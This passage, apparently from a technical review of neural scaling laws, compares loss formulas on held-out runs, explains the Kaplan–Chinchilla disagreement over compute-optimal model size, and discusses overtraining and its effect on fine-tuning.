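A stronger test is to fit the constants on some runs and predict others. Five or six adjustable constants can compensate for a wrong formula within the range of the fitted runs, but they can't be adjusted to match runs left out of the fit. The test is hardest when the held-out runs are much larger than the fitted ones, because competing formulas' predictions diverge at that scale.

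In 2019, Rosenfeld and colleagues tested whether their formula, fitted to small networks, could predict the errors of larger ones. For ImageNet, they fitted it to 20 networks with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters, trained on at most an eighth of the images, and then predicted the errors of six larger networks. The predicted errors were on average 4.5% too high, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. For a text dataset of 100 million words, the same procedure gave an average deviation of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 1.7%. These are good predictions for a jump of at most 16-fold in size and 8-fold in data, but the ImageNet predictions were mostly too high, which suggests a slight flaw in the formula rather than just noise.

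Runs are harder to predict when they use much more compute than the runs used to fit the formula. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) first tested the additive formula on Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. The formula described the runs well when it was fitted to all of them. Its predictions were visibly worse when it was fitted only to the runs that used less compute, and the largest held-out run used 50 times as much compute as the largest fitted one. Li and Maddison then trained their own language models, with up to 2 billion parameters, and compared the additive formula with one derived from a simplified picture of training.

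In that picture, training is a noisy descent into a bowl with infinitely many directions, some steep and some nearly flat. A network with N parameters can move only along the N steepest directions. Its loss has four parts: the irreducible loss, the height that remains because the network cannot move in the other directions, the height that remains because training was too short, and the height added by the noise of small batches. The second part is a size floor, and for large N it shrinks as a power of N, as in the additive formula. The fourth part accounts for batch size, which the additive formula ignores.

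The table gives the average error of both formulas, as Huber loss in units of 10⁻⁵. The compute gap is the ratio of compute between the largest held-out run and the largest fitted one. The first row comes from a smaller set of models trained on different text.

| Compute gap | Additive, fitted runs | Additive, held-out runs | Noisy quadratic, fitted runs | Noisy quadratic, held-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
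| 6-fold | 0.7 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 64-fold | 1.0 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 1,024-fold | 0.8 | 9.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

The additive formula fitted the known runs about three times as closely as the noisy quadratic formula but predicted the new ones less well. Li and Maddison found that its predictions were about as good up to a gap of about 20-fold and much worse from 100-fold. The experiment was a little artificial, with a vocabulary of only 3,000 tokens and passages of 128 tokens. But the same decline appeared in Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, so the small vocabulary is unlikely to be the reason.

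The additive formula has predicted losses accurately in particle physics. Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, trained transformers to classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, into 210 categories. They fitted the formula to 136 runs of at most 3 × 10¹⁸ operations each, then trained five networks with 16 million to 397 million parameters on up to 113 times as much compute. The formula's predictions were all within 0.7% of the measured loss, with an average error of 0.26%.

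That is impressive, but the five measured losses ran only from 0.786 down to 0.758, so a single guess in the middle would have been within 2% of all of them. The runs also provide little evidence about size floors, because the fitted size term was only about 0.05 for the smallest of the five networks and 0.02 for the largest. The data term made up nearly all the rest of the loss. Uslu and colleagues could not determine the irreducible loss, since values from 0 to about 0.2 fitted equally well. Their predictions still succeeded, so a formula can evidently forecast larger runs accurately even when its floor is unknown.

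### Letting the effect of data depend on size

Rosenfeld and colleagues' argument allowed the data exponent to vary with size, and several groups have since stopped treating it as a constant. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, who trained the Farseer grid, proposed

L = F(N) + B(N)/D^β(N).

F(N) is the size floor. The coefficient B and the exponent β of the data term now depend on N. Each of the three functions has the form exp(u·N^v + w), which makes nine constants in all.

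Li and colleagues fitted the nine in stages. For each network size, they computed how much the loss dropped from one token budget to the next, which was about 1.4 times as large. Taking differences removes everything that does not depend on D, so the unknown floor can't distort the result. On logarithmic axes these drops lay close to a straight line, whose slope and height gave β and B for that size. They then drew smooth curves through the values for all sizes. Finally, they subtracted the data term from the measured losses and took the remainder as their estimate of F(N). For any one size, the remainder hardly varied with the amount of data, with a scatter of 0.002 bits per character or less, while its value was always above 0.21.

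A remainder that stays the same at every amount of data is better evidence of a size floor than a close overall fit is. But this evidence still depends on the power law continuing past the end of the grid, at 512 billion tokens. If the drops in loss shrank more slowly beyond that point, the true floor would be lower.

The formula predicted new runs well. When it was fitted only to networks with up to 1.9 billion parameters, its predictions for networks with 6.4 billion were off by 0.6%. Including networks with up to 5.4 billion parameters in the fit reduced the error to 0.06%. Li and colleagues also trained networks at six points outside the grid, including one with 25.1 billion parameters. The formula's average error on these was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the additive formula, and its error for the largest network was 0.47%. With a mixture of English and Chinese text, a new fit predicted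 the held-out networks to within 0.08%.

Videau and colleagues later compared this formula with the additive one and with their own coupled formula on two grids. They held out the largest networks, the largest amounts of data, and a few runs beyond the grid in both directions. The table gives the average error in percent.

| Held-out runs | Additive | Farseer | Coupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer grid, larger networks | 1.48 | 2.37 | 0.47 |
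| Farseer grid, more data | 1.98 | 4.13 | 0.88 |
| Farseer grid, both | 2.46 | 2.43 | 2.31 |
| Meta's grid, larger networks | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Meta's grid, more data | 1.44 | 4.45 | 0.58 |
| Meta's grid, both | 5.17 | 3.98 | 0.70 |

Within the grids, the additive formula accounted for more than 99% of the variation in loss. Its errors were small in the middle and grew towards the corners, where a network had very little or very much text for its size. Its predictions were too high at some corners and too low at others, as expected if a formula leaves out an interaction. Adding one constant removed most of these errors, except at the far end of the Farseer grid, where all three formulas were about equally accurate. On models trained on code and on Hoffmann and colleagues' original runs, where the interaction is weak, the coupled formula was no more accurate than the additive one.

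The poor results for the Farseer formula conflict with those of Li and colleagues. Videau and colleagues tried several fitting methods, including the one Li and colleagues used, without much improvement, and they suggest that nine constants may be hard to fit. But in *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026), the same formula predicted the runs that used the most compute in the Farseer grid with a typical error of about 0.7%, compared with 2.2% for the additive formula. So the disagreement probably has more to do with fitting than with the formula itself.

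An experiment outside language gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion as the Farseer formula. Čadež and Kim (2025), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression*, trained networks to estimate three physical properties of a magnetic material from simulated images. They used 224 to 114,688 examples and fully connected networks with about 80,000 to 10 million parameters. For the strength of the coupling between neighbouring atoms, the data exponent rose from 0.8 in the smallest networks to 1.8 in larger ones, and the size exponent rose from 0.22 with little data to 0.99 with much more. Both exponents would be constant in an additive formula. For another property, the angle between the material's two layers, the error fell as networks grew, but irregularly and not as a power law. Beyond about 28,000 examples, the power laws in the amount of data no longer held for any of the three properties.

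Čadež and Kim present their results as evidence for scaling laws, and each curve does follow a power law over much of its range, but the exponents are not the same for all sizes and datasets. Two problems weaken the evidence that the exponents differ. First, the errors for the angle became so small that the limited precision of the arithmetic probably affected them. Second, Čadež and Kim fitted power laws with no constant term. If the small networks were approaching a size floor, their curves would bend, and a straight line fitted to a bending curve has a shallower slope. Some of the apparent change in the exponent could therefore come from a size floor.

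### Separating training time from distinct data

All these formulas except the noisy quadratic one use a single quantity, D, for the data. This causes trouble when a network goes through the same examples many times. Bryant and Liu therefore count the distinct examples, D, separately from the total number processed, T, and add up three causes of poor performance:

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ.

They call these undercapacity, undertraining and overfitting. The loss is then

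L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h),

where L₀ is the loss of a network that has learned nothing. For a language model, L₀ is the logarithm of the vocabulary size. When h is small the formula is close to E + (L₀ − E)·h, and for a single pass through plenty of data this is the additive formula again. When h is large the loss approaches L₀ instead of growing without limit.

With unlimited distinct data and unlimited training, only a/N^α remains in h, and the loss is as low as the network's size allows. If the network grows without limit while the data stay fixed, the overfitting term grows too and the loss climbs back to L₀. Kaplan and colleagues had expected larger networks always to do better as long as training stops at the right moment. Bryant and Liu also take the lowest loss during each run, but their formula has a best network size for any finite dataset. When they trained small networks to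 recognize handwritten digits, the best size for the full set of 60,000 images was around 250,000 parameters.

They compared their formula with five others on nine sets of runs. Four sets were their own experiments, on digits, photographs, the flow of fluids through porous material and simple children's stories, and five were published grids of language models. They tested each set twice, holding out roughly a tenth of the runs each time, either those that used the most compute or those with the most distinct data. Their formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and in those 16 the best competing formula's error was usually about 1.5 times as large. On the runs by Hoffmann and colleagues that used the most compute, their formula's error was about 0.8%, against 2.3% for the additive formula.

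The additive formula was bound to do badly in Bryant and Liu's own experiments, where networks saw the same examples repeatedly. The published grids are a fairer test because only one of them includes repeated text. The new formula came first in all ten comparisons on those grids, though its lead over the Farseer formula on the Farseer grid was slight. The new formula has eight adjustable constants and the additive formula has five, but extra constants do not by themselves improve predictions for runs outside the fit, as the Farseer formula, with nine, showed on Meta's grid. Holding out a tenth of the runs is an easier test than Li and Maddison's thousandfold jump in compute.

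Both cases where Bryant and Liu's formula was less accurate than another came from their own experiments. For the digits with the most distinct images, the plain additive formula was slightly more accurate. For the most expensive runs on children's stories, a formula designed for repeated data had less than half the error of theirs. They responded by adding a method for putting error bars on any fitted formula's predictions.

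## How fast must model size grow as data grows?

How fast model size must grow with data depends on the goal. One goal is to keep a lack of parameters from becoming the main limit on the loss as the dataset grows. Another is to split a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens so that the loss is as low as possible. Kaplan and colleagues found very different growth rates for these two goals, while Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives the same rate for both.

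### Keeping size and data in balance

Model size keeps pace with the data when the ratio between the size term and the data term of the loss stays constant. In Kaplan and colleagues' bracketed formula, the size term is proportional to 1/N^0.74 and the data term to 1/D, so D must grow as N^0.74. Eight times the parameters then need only about five times the data, and doubling the data requires about 2.5 times the parameters.

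The group also estimated that a network with N parameters needs at least 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens of text to keep the penalty for limited data smaller than the chance variation between runs. For 1 billion parameters, that is 23 billion tokens, or 23 per parameter. For 100 billion parameters, far beyond the networks they trained, the rule gives only 7 per parameter.

In the additive formula, the terms are A/N^α and B/D^β, and their ratio stays constant if

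N ∝ D^(β/α).

With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, the exponent β/α is 1.05, so doubling the data requires 2.07 times the parameters. The exponent's standard error is about 0.08, so the fit is also consistent with exactly proportional growth. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original, unrounded constants, the exponent is 0.84, and doubling the data requires 1.8 times the parameters.

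In experiments by Hestness and colleagues, model size grew more slowly than the data. Their word-level language models needed only 5 to 6 times as many parameters for ten times as much text, whereas the N^0.74 rule gives more than 20 times as many. Part of the gap may arise because Kaplan and colleagues used safeguards against overfitting and Hestness and colleagues did not.

### Spending a fixed budget

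With a fixed computation C, every added parameter costs training tokens, because D = C/(6N). The additive formula then becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β.

A larger N lowers the second term and raises the third. At the best size, a small percentage increase in N lowers one by exactly as much as it raises the other, which means that αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Solving for N and D gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)).

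If α and β are equal, N and D both grow as the square root of the computation. The condition for compute-optimal training also fixes the ratio between the size term and the data term, so compute-optimal networks form one of the balanced series described above, and N again grows as D^(β/α). With the refitted constants, the best amount of text is about 23 billion tokens for 1 billion parameters (23 tokens per parameter) and 1.3 trillion for 70 billion parameters (18 per parameter). Both ratios are close to the widely used rule of 20.

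For this question, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a second formula instead of using their bracketed one. It predicts the loss from the number of parameters and training steps when text is plentiful. Their runs used a fixed batch of about half a million tokens, so they adjusted the results to estimate how much computation would have been needed with smaller, more compute-efficient batches. They found N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27. With ten times the computation, a model should then have 5.4 times the parameters and train on only 1.9 times the tokens, whereas the square-root rule gives 3.2 times as many of each. On this path, doubling the data comes with about 6.5 times the parameters, far more than the 2.5 times needed for balance.

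"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" points out a conflict in its own results. On the compute-optimal path, data grow roughly as C^0.26, but the N^0.74 rule requires C^0.54. The predicted loss would therefore eventually fall below what that amount of text allows, even if the network never read any of it twice. The paper estimates that this happens at about 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 8.6 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten. It concludes that its laws must break down by then, and conjectures that language models might at that point have extracted all the reliable information in text. That compute budget is only about one and a half times Chinchilla's, and later experiments support the simpler explanation that the exponent of 0.73 for model size was too high.

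### Three estimates from more than 400 runs

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways:

1. **Training curves.** They trained networks with 70 million to 10 billion parameters four times each, with learning-rate schedules whose lengths differed by up to a factor of 16. After smoothing each loss curve, they looked up which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 amounts of computation, and fitted power laws to the sizes and token counts of the winners. The winning points all lay in the last 15% of a run, where the learning rate had nearly finished falling.
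2. **Equal computation.** They fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations and trained networks of many sizes, up to 16 billion parameters, on whatever number of tokens used up the budget. Small networks did badly because they were small, and large ones because they had read too little. Plotted against size, the final losses formed a valley. A parabola fitted to each valley gave the best size for that budget, and a power law through the nine best sizes gave the growth rate.
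3. **Parametric fit.** They fitted the additive formula to the final losses of all these runs and calculated the best split from its constants, as above.

The table gives the exponent of N in each case. The exponent of D is 1 minus that number.

| Method | Exponent of N | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.488–0.502 |
| Equal computation | 0.49 | 0.462–0.534 |
| Parametric fit, as published | 0.46 | 0.454–0.455 |
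| Parametric fit, refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.51 | 0.49–0.54 |

The published interval for the parametric fit is suspiciously narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval of that width would require about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeating the fit on many random resamples of the runs and measuring how much the results vary. But their fitting program stopped too early on the resamples as well, so the constants hardly moved from their starting values and the results were almost identical. Besiroglu and colleagues' own bootstrap gave a standard error of 0.018 and an interval about 50 times as wide.

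The correction matters more for the recommended ratio than for the exponent. The published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the refitted constants imply about 20, in line with the other two methods. The exponent is still uncertain enough to affect long extrapolations. Starting from 20 tokens per parameter, a thousandfold increase in computation would change the best ratio to about 23 at one end of the exponent's refitted interval and about 12 at the other.

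Fitting parabolas may also introduce a small error. Mlodozeniec and Frei cite a 2026 paper by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in such fits. One possible source of bias is that the valley in the additive formula is symmetrical on a logarithmic axis only under special conditions, such as equal exponents. Otherwise one side is steeper, and the lowest point of a fitted parabola can miss the true minimum.

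Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the equal-computation method on two other collections and got exponents of 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for computer code. They also found that the best model size grew more slowly at the largest budgets than a power law predicts, so they may have overestimated the best size for very large runs.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

For a budget of 10²¹ operations, Kaplan and colleagues' law gives an optimal size of 4.7 billion parameters, while the training-curve method gives 2.9 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues first tested these predictions directly at this small scale. They trained one network of roughly each size, with the same ratio of depth to width, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

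Hoffmann and colleagues tested their three methods at large scale against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher had only about 1 training token per parameter, which was typical of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had fewer than 2, and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia had half a token. The methods put the best model size for Gopher's compute budget between 40 billion and 70 billion parameters. The researchers chose 70 billion and trained that model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

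Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of test texts. Because Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text, more of the test material may have been in its training data, so the researchers put more weight on tests where such leakage is less likely. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in 4. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning and language problems, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

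Chinchilla also differed from Gopher in using an improved training algorithm, a slightly different vocabulary and a somewhat different mixture of texts, and its training kept a more precise copy of the parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the improved algorithm alone lowers the loss, so part of Chinchilla's lead comes from the algorithm rather than from model size. Two runs at a single budget also can't determine a growth rate. They do show that Gopher was too large for its budget, which no one had expected from the 0.73 exponent.

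The refitted formula suggests that being the wrong size raised Gopher's loss by only 0.026 nats, to 2.000 compared with Chinchilla's 1.974. But loss falls so slowly at this scale that a compute-optimal network would have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's computation. Near the optimum, model size affects loss much less. At Chinchilla's budget, training with 11 tokens per parameter instead of 18 would raise the loss by less than 0.001 nats. A small amount of noise can therefore shift the estimated optimum a long way, and estimates that differ by a factor of two may work equally well in practice.

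### Why the two groups disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate schedule explained why their result differed from that of Kaplan and colleagues. Kaplan's team had used a single schedule of about 130 billion tokens and treated the losses partway through as the results of shorter runs, which made short training look worse than it was. Hoffmann's team showed that a schedule that doesn't match the length of training raises the loss, but not that it changes the best split of compute between model size and data.

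Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this and other explanations with more than 900 training runs. They reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' result with 16 network sizes between 5 million and 901 million parameters, then corrected one thing at a time. The table shows the exponent of N after each step on two collections of web text. For the second collection, it also shows the range of the best number of tokens per parameter across compute budgets.

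| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb | Tokens per parameter (RefinedWeb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8–1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9–232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7–50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10–39 |
| Tuned settings, constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14–16 |

The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' measured exponent was 0.88 before they adjusted it for batch size.

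The last layer of a language model turns its internal signals into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they counted a network's size and computation. In Porian and colleagues' networks, the layer accounts for about 10% of the computation in the largest and about 90% in the smallest. Leaving it out made small networks seem to need much less computation than they did, so the estimated best network size for a small computing budget was too low. The error nearly disappears for large budgets, so the line relating best network size to budget was too steep.

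Warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate rises, had a similar effect. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or 1.6 billion tokens, for every network, which is longer than the entire ideal training run for many small networks. A small network therefore had to train on more text than would otherwise have been best to benefit from the full learning rate, and training on that much text with a fixed compute budget requires an even smaller network. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

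Matching the learning rate decay to the length of each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended, lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. Tuning the batch size, the learning rate and one other setting of the training algorithm separately for each network size, the last correction, mattered more. With half a million tokens per batch, small networks had finished their best runs after a few hundred steps, which is probably too few. After this tuning, Porian and colleagues got an exponent of 0.50 on RefinedWeb without any learning rate decay, and their predicted model size for Chinchilla's budget was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. So the decay schedule does not explain the disagreement, although decay does lower the loss.

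They also undid the counting and warmup corrections while keeping the tuned settings. The exponent rose to 0.72, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues published after adjusting for batch size.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. If a network's width and depth grow in proportion, its width and embedding table both grow as the cube root of its size. Using the networks in Hoffmann and colleagues' study, they found that the total parameter count is about N + 47,491 × N^(1/3), where N excludes embeddings. The embedding table makes up half of the total when N is 10 million, but adds less than 5% when N is 1 billion.

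They then used the additive formula to generate artificial loss curves for 20 networks covering Kaplan and colleagues' range of sizes. When they excluded embeddings and looked for the best sizes, the exponent was 0.74 with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones, although the formula implies 0.46 and 0.51 respectively. They confirmed the effect in a small experiment with five real networks of 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters, where the same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 with embeddings excluded.

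Both papers attribute the largest share to counting. They differ on warmup, which Pearce and Song did not vary and expected to be minor. Porian and colleagues' account is more complete because they measured warmup's effect directly, in experiments with roughly a thousand times as much computation. However, they tuned their settings for runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which could favour that ratio. They argue that this matters little because their original settings had favoured longer runs at small scale, so those runs would have gained less from further tuning.

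*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* shows why miscounting parameters can change the estimate of how fast models should grow. Multiplying every parameter count by the same factor changes the estimated best ratio of training tokens to parameters, but the ratio stays constant across compute budgets. Adding a fixed number to every count changes the counts for small networks by a large percentage and those for large networks hardly at all, so the best ratio appears to rise or fall with compute. Leaving out embeddings is roughly this kind of error. The paper also found that Hoffmann and colleagues' published parameter counts differ by up to 15% from counts calculated from the model designs they described, but the best ratio stays near 20 with either set.

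### How the best ratio varies

*Power Lines* (2025) notes that replications have found best ratios close to 20 tokens per parameter. But the best ratio depends on what the tokens are and how the network is built and trained.

**Data quality.** DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in 2024 that better text favours larger networks and fewer tokens per parameter. Its exponent for N was 0.578 on OpenWebText2, which it considered its best collection. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same text and suspect that DeepSeek's larger runs had to repeat some of it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared several methods of selecting text from two large web collections. With every method, the best ratio was usually 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, with no clear trend as computation grew. Selection made no measurable difference to the ratio in that study,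 so the low ratio must have another cause, such as the underlying collections or the training set-up. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) proposes adding data quality to the additive formula, on the grounds that a billion good tokens can be worth far more than a billion noisy ones.

**Token length.** A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces produces fewer tokens from the same text. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) varied this length and found that the best number of *bytes* per parameter stayed nearly constant while the best number of tokens per parameter changed. If tokens become twice as long, an optimum of 20 tokens per parameter becomes roughly 10. Studies with different tokenizers can therefore report different ratios even when their networks needed the same amount of text.

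**Batch size.** Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, replaced the data term of the additive formula with two terms, one for the batch size M in tokens and one for the number of steps K:

L = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ.

Here C is a constant and M × K is the total number of tokens. In this formula, the best batch size for a given D does not depend on network size. In a fit to 246 published runs, it is about 0.67 × D^0.57, or 80,000 tokens for a run of 1 billion tokens and 5 million for one of 1.4 trillion. If every run uses its best batch size, the two terms combine into a single power of D and the formula reduces to the additive one.

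If the batch size stays fixed, the loss falls faster as D grows, because longer runs are also closer to the length that suits the batch. This makes the exponents for data and for the best network size too large, which fits what Porian and colleagues saw when they replaced a fixed batch size with tuned ones. Schaipp's formula is less reliable for the effect of network size, since its irreducible loss was near zero on one set of runs.

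The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the architecture. A mixture-of-experts model switches on only some groups of its parameters, called experts, for each token. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) found that with more experts, a fixed budget is best spent on fewer active parameters and more tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) also found that the best number of active parameters falls as models use a smaller share of their experts, while the best *total* number rises and the loss falls at every budget tested. The best ratio of tokens to active parameters therefore rises, so the figure of 20 from ordinary transformers doesn't carry over. The best ratio may also depend on the skill. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that reasoning performance peaks near 20 tokens per total parameter, while memorization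 favours fewer.

Other kinds of network and data can change the growth rate as well as the ratio. Porian and colleagues cite an exponent of 0.35 for image networks made only of fully connected layers, which means data should grow much faster than parameters. *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) reports that, for networks trained on written descriptions of molecules, the best number of tokens per parameter fell steadily as computation rose from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations, so parameters should grow faster than data. Those budgets are all smaller than any in Hoffmann and colleagues' equal-computation runs, and counting, warmup and batch size distorted the early language results at small budgets. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many leave out details needed to check for such distortions.

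## How far can one grow without the other?

Many developers increase training data without increasing model size, which should not get them far if the two must grow together. Meta trained its language model Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, when about 20 is compute-optimal. Smaller models often get even more text for their size. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) gives figures for 257 language models. Among ordinary models, the median was 210 tokens per parameter for those with 10 to 100 billion parameters, 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion, and about 6,800 for those with less than 1 billion. The median mixture-of-experts model had 1,640 tokens per active parameter.

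### Why developers overtrain

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the cost of running a model to the compute-optimal calculation. Running a model takes 2N operations per token, because there is no backward pass. If users will send and receive D_use tokens over the model's lifetime, the total is

6ND + 2N·D_use.

The developer chooses the N and D that minimize this total while reaching a given loss. The calculation assumes the developer can forecast demand, and that two models with the same loss attract the same demand.

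The table applies this reasoning to Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted formula. The network in each row reaches the same loss, 2.131 nats. The last column gives the number of tokens processed in use beyond which the smaller network takes less compute overall than the one with 10 billion parameters.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training operations | Break-even use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
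| 10 billion | 200 billion | 20 | 1.2 × 10²² | – |
| 5 billion | 500 billion | 100 | 1.5 × 10²² | 300 billion |
| 2 billion | 13 trillion | 6,700 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 9 trillion |
| 1.45 billion | unlimited | – | – | never |

Halving the network raises the computation needed to reach the same loss by only 25%, and a popular model soon saves more than that in use. Shrinking it to a fifth takes 67 times as much text and 13 times the training computation. At about a seventh of the original size, the lowest loss the network can approach equals the target, so no amount of text is enough. Overtraining can therefore replace many parameters, but each further cut in size requires more extra training than the last.

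Sardana and colleagues used Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants to calculate how much computation a developer would save by training a smaller model on more text. Matching the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one would save 17% of all computation if the developer expects 2 trillion tokens of use. To match a 30-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28%.

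The savings in money can be larger than the savings in computation, because processors typically reach 40–60% of their peak speed in training but sometimes only about 1% when a model writes its answer one token at a time. With 2 trillion tokens of use, a compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters needs 1.3% more computation than the best alternative of equal quality, but costs 36% more than the cheapest one.

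Small models have a further advantage when a system can make several attempts at a problem, because each attempt takes less compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) found that overtraining is worthwhile when the compute budget for running a model is used for repeated sampling.

### Do overtrained models escape the size floor?

Sardana and colleagues also looked for a point at which small models stop improving. They trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. The smallest model's loss was still falling after 1.5 trillion tokens, or 10,000 per parameter. The larger models, which got at most 1,000 tokens per parameter, did not plateau either. Average scores on a broad set of tests rose as loss fell.

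This does not contradict a size floor. The refitted additive formula, which includes such a floor, predicts that the loss of a network with 150 million parameters will fall by 0.10 nats between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens per parameter, and will then still be 0.07 nats above its floor. By the same formula, a network with 1 billion parameters would reach a lower loss than that after only 20 billion tokens, using about an eleventh of the computation. For a model the size of Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, more text could lower the loss by only another 0.03 nats, while more parameters could lower it by 0.17. These figures are only illustrations, because the constants come from other models and other text.

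Including long runs also raises the estimate of the floor. Sardana and colleagues first fitted the additive formula to their runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter. As they added runs with higher ratios, the formula predicted less benefit from extra text. Their rounded constants put the floor for 150 million parameters at about 1.8 nats in the first fit and about 2.6 in the fit to all runs. The second figure is imprecise because none of the fits described the smallest model's longest runs well, but it suggests that fits to ordinary runs overestimate how much a small network can improve with more text.

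Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, predicted the losses of overtrained models more successfully. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, with between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter. For each fixed ratio of at least 20, the reducible loss fell as a power of the training computation, and the exponent was about the same at every ratio. To explain this, they assumed equal exponents for size and data in the additive formula, and rewrote it in terms of the computation C = 6ND and the ratio M = D/N:

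L = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η))·C^(−η),

where η is half the common exponent. A higher M changes the factor in brackets but not the rate at which the loss falls with C. If the common exponent is 0.35, training at 32 times the best ratio raises the reducible loss by about 19% over the lowest value possible with the same computation.

Five small training runs, four with 20 tokens per parameter and one with 320, were enough to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%. Training that model took 300 times as much computation as the five runs together.

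At a fixed ratio of text to parameters, more computation means more of both, so the constant exponent doesn't show what happens when only the text grows. If N stays fixed instead, M/C equals 1/(6N²), so the term aM^η·C^(−η) stays constant as the text grows. This constant is the size floor, and it is part of the same formula that predicted the overtrained run so well.

The two studies' apparent disagreement about whether such losses are predictable may come from how far they extrapolated. Gadre and colleagues' target had only twice the highest ratio in their fit, whereas Sardana and colleagues extrapolated from at most 100 tokens per parameter to as many as 10,000. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested whether 24 published sets of runs had a wide enough range of ratios for reliable extrapolation, and 13 failed.

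### When longer training backfires

Developers usually fine-tune a language model before releasing it. After the main training, called pretraining, they train it a little further on a narrower set of examples, such as instructions with good answers. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pretraining can make the fine-tuned model worse even though it improves the pretrained one.

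The researchers fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining, using the learning rate that worked best for each version on the new task. After fine-tuning on conversations, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. Overall, the 3 trillion version was no better than one pretrained on 1.5 trillion, half as many tokens. With fine-tuning on images and text, longer pretraining kept improving the new skill, but some older skills declined.

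Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is at most about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so the effect could still appear with more training.

The saved versions all came from one run with a falling learning rate, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of text. To remove this difference, the group trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. When they then added random noise to the parameters, the same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. Fine-tuning had a similar effect. Even with the best fine-tuning learning rate for each task, longer initial training eventually made a model with 30 million parameters worse at predicting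 ordinary web text after fine-tuning on four of six tasks, and worse at the new task itself on two.

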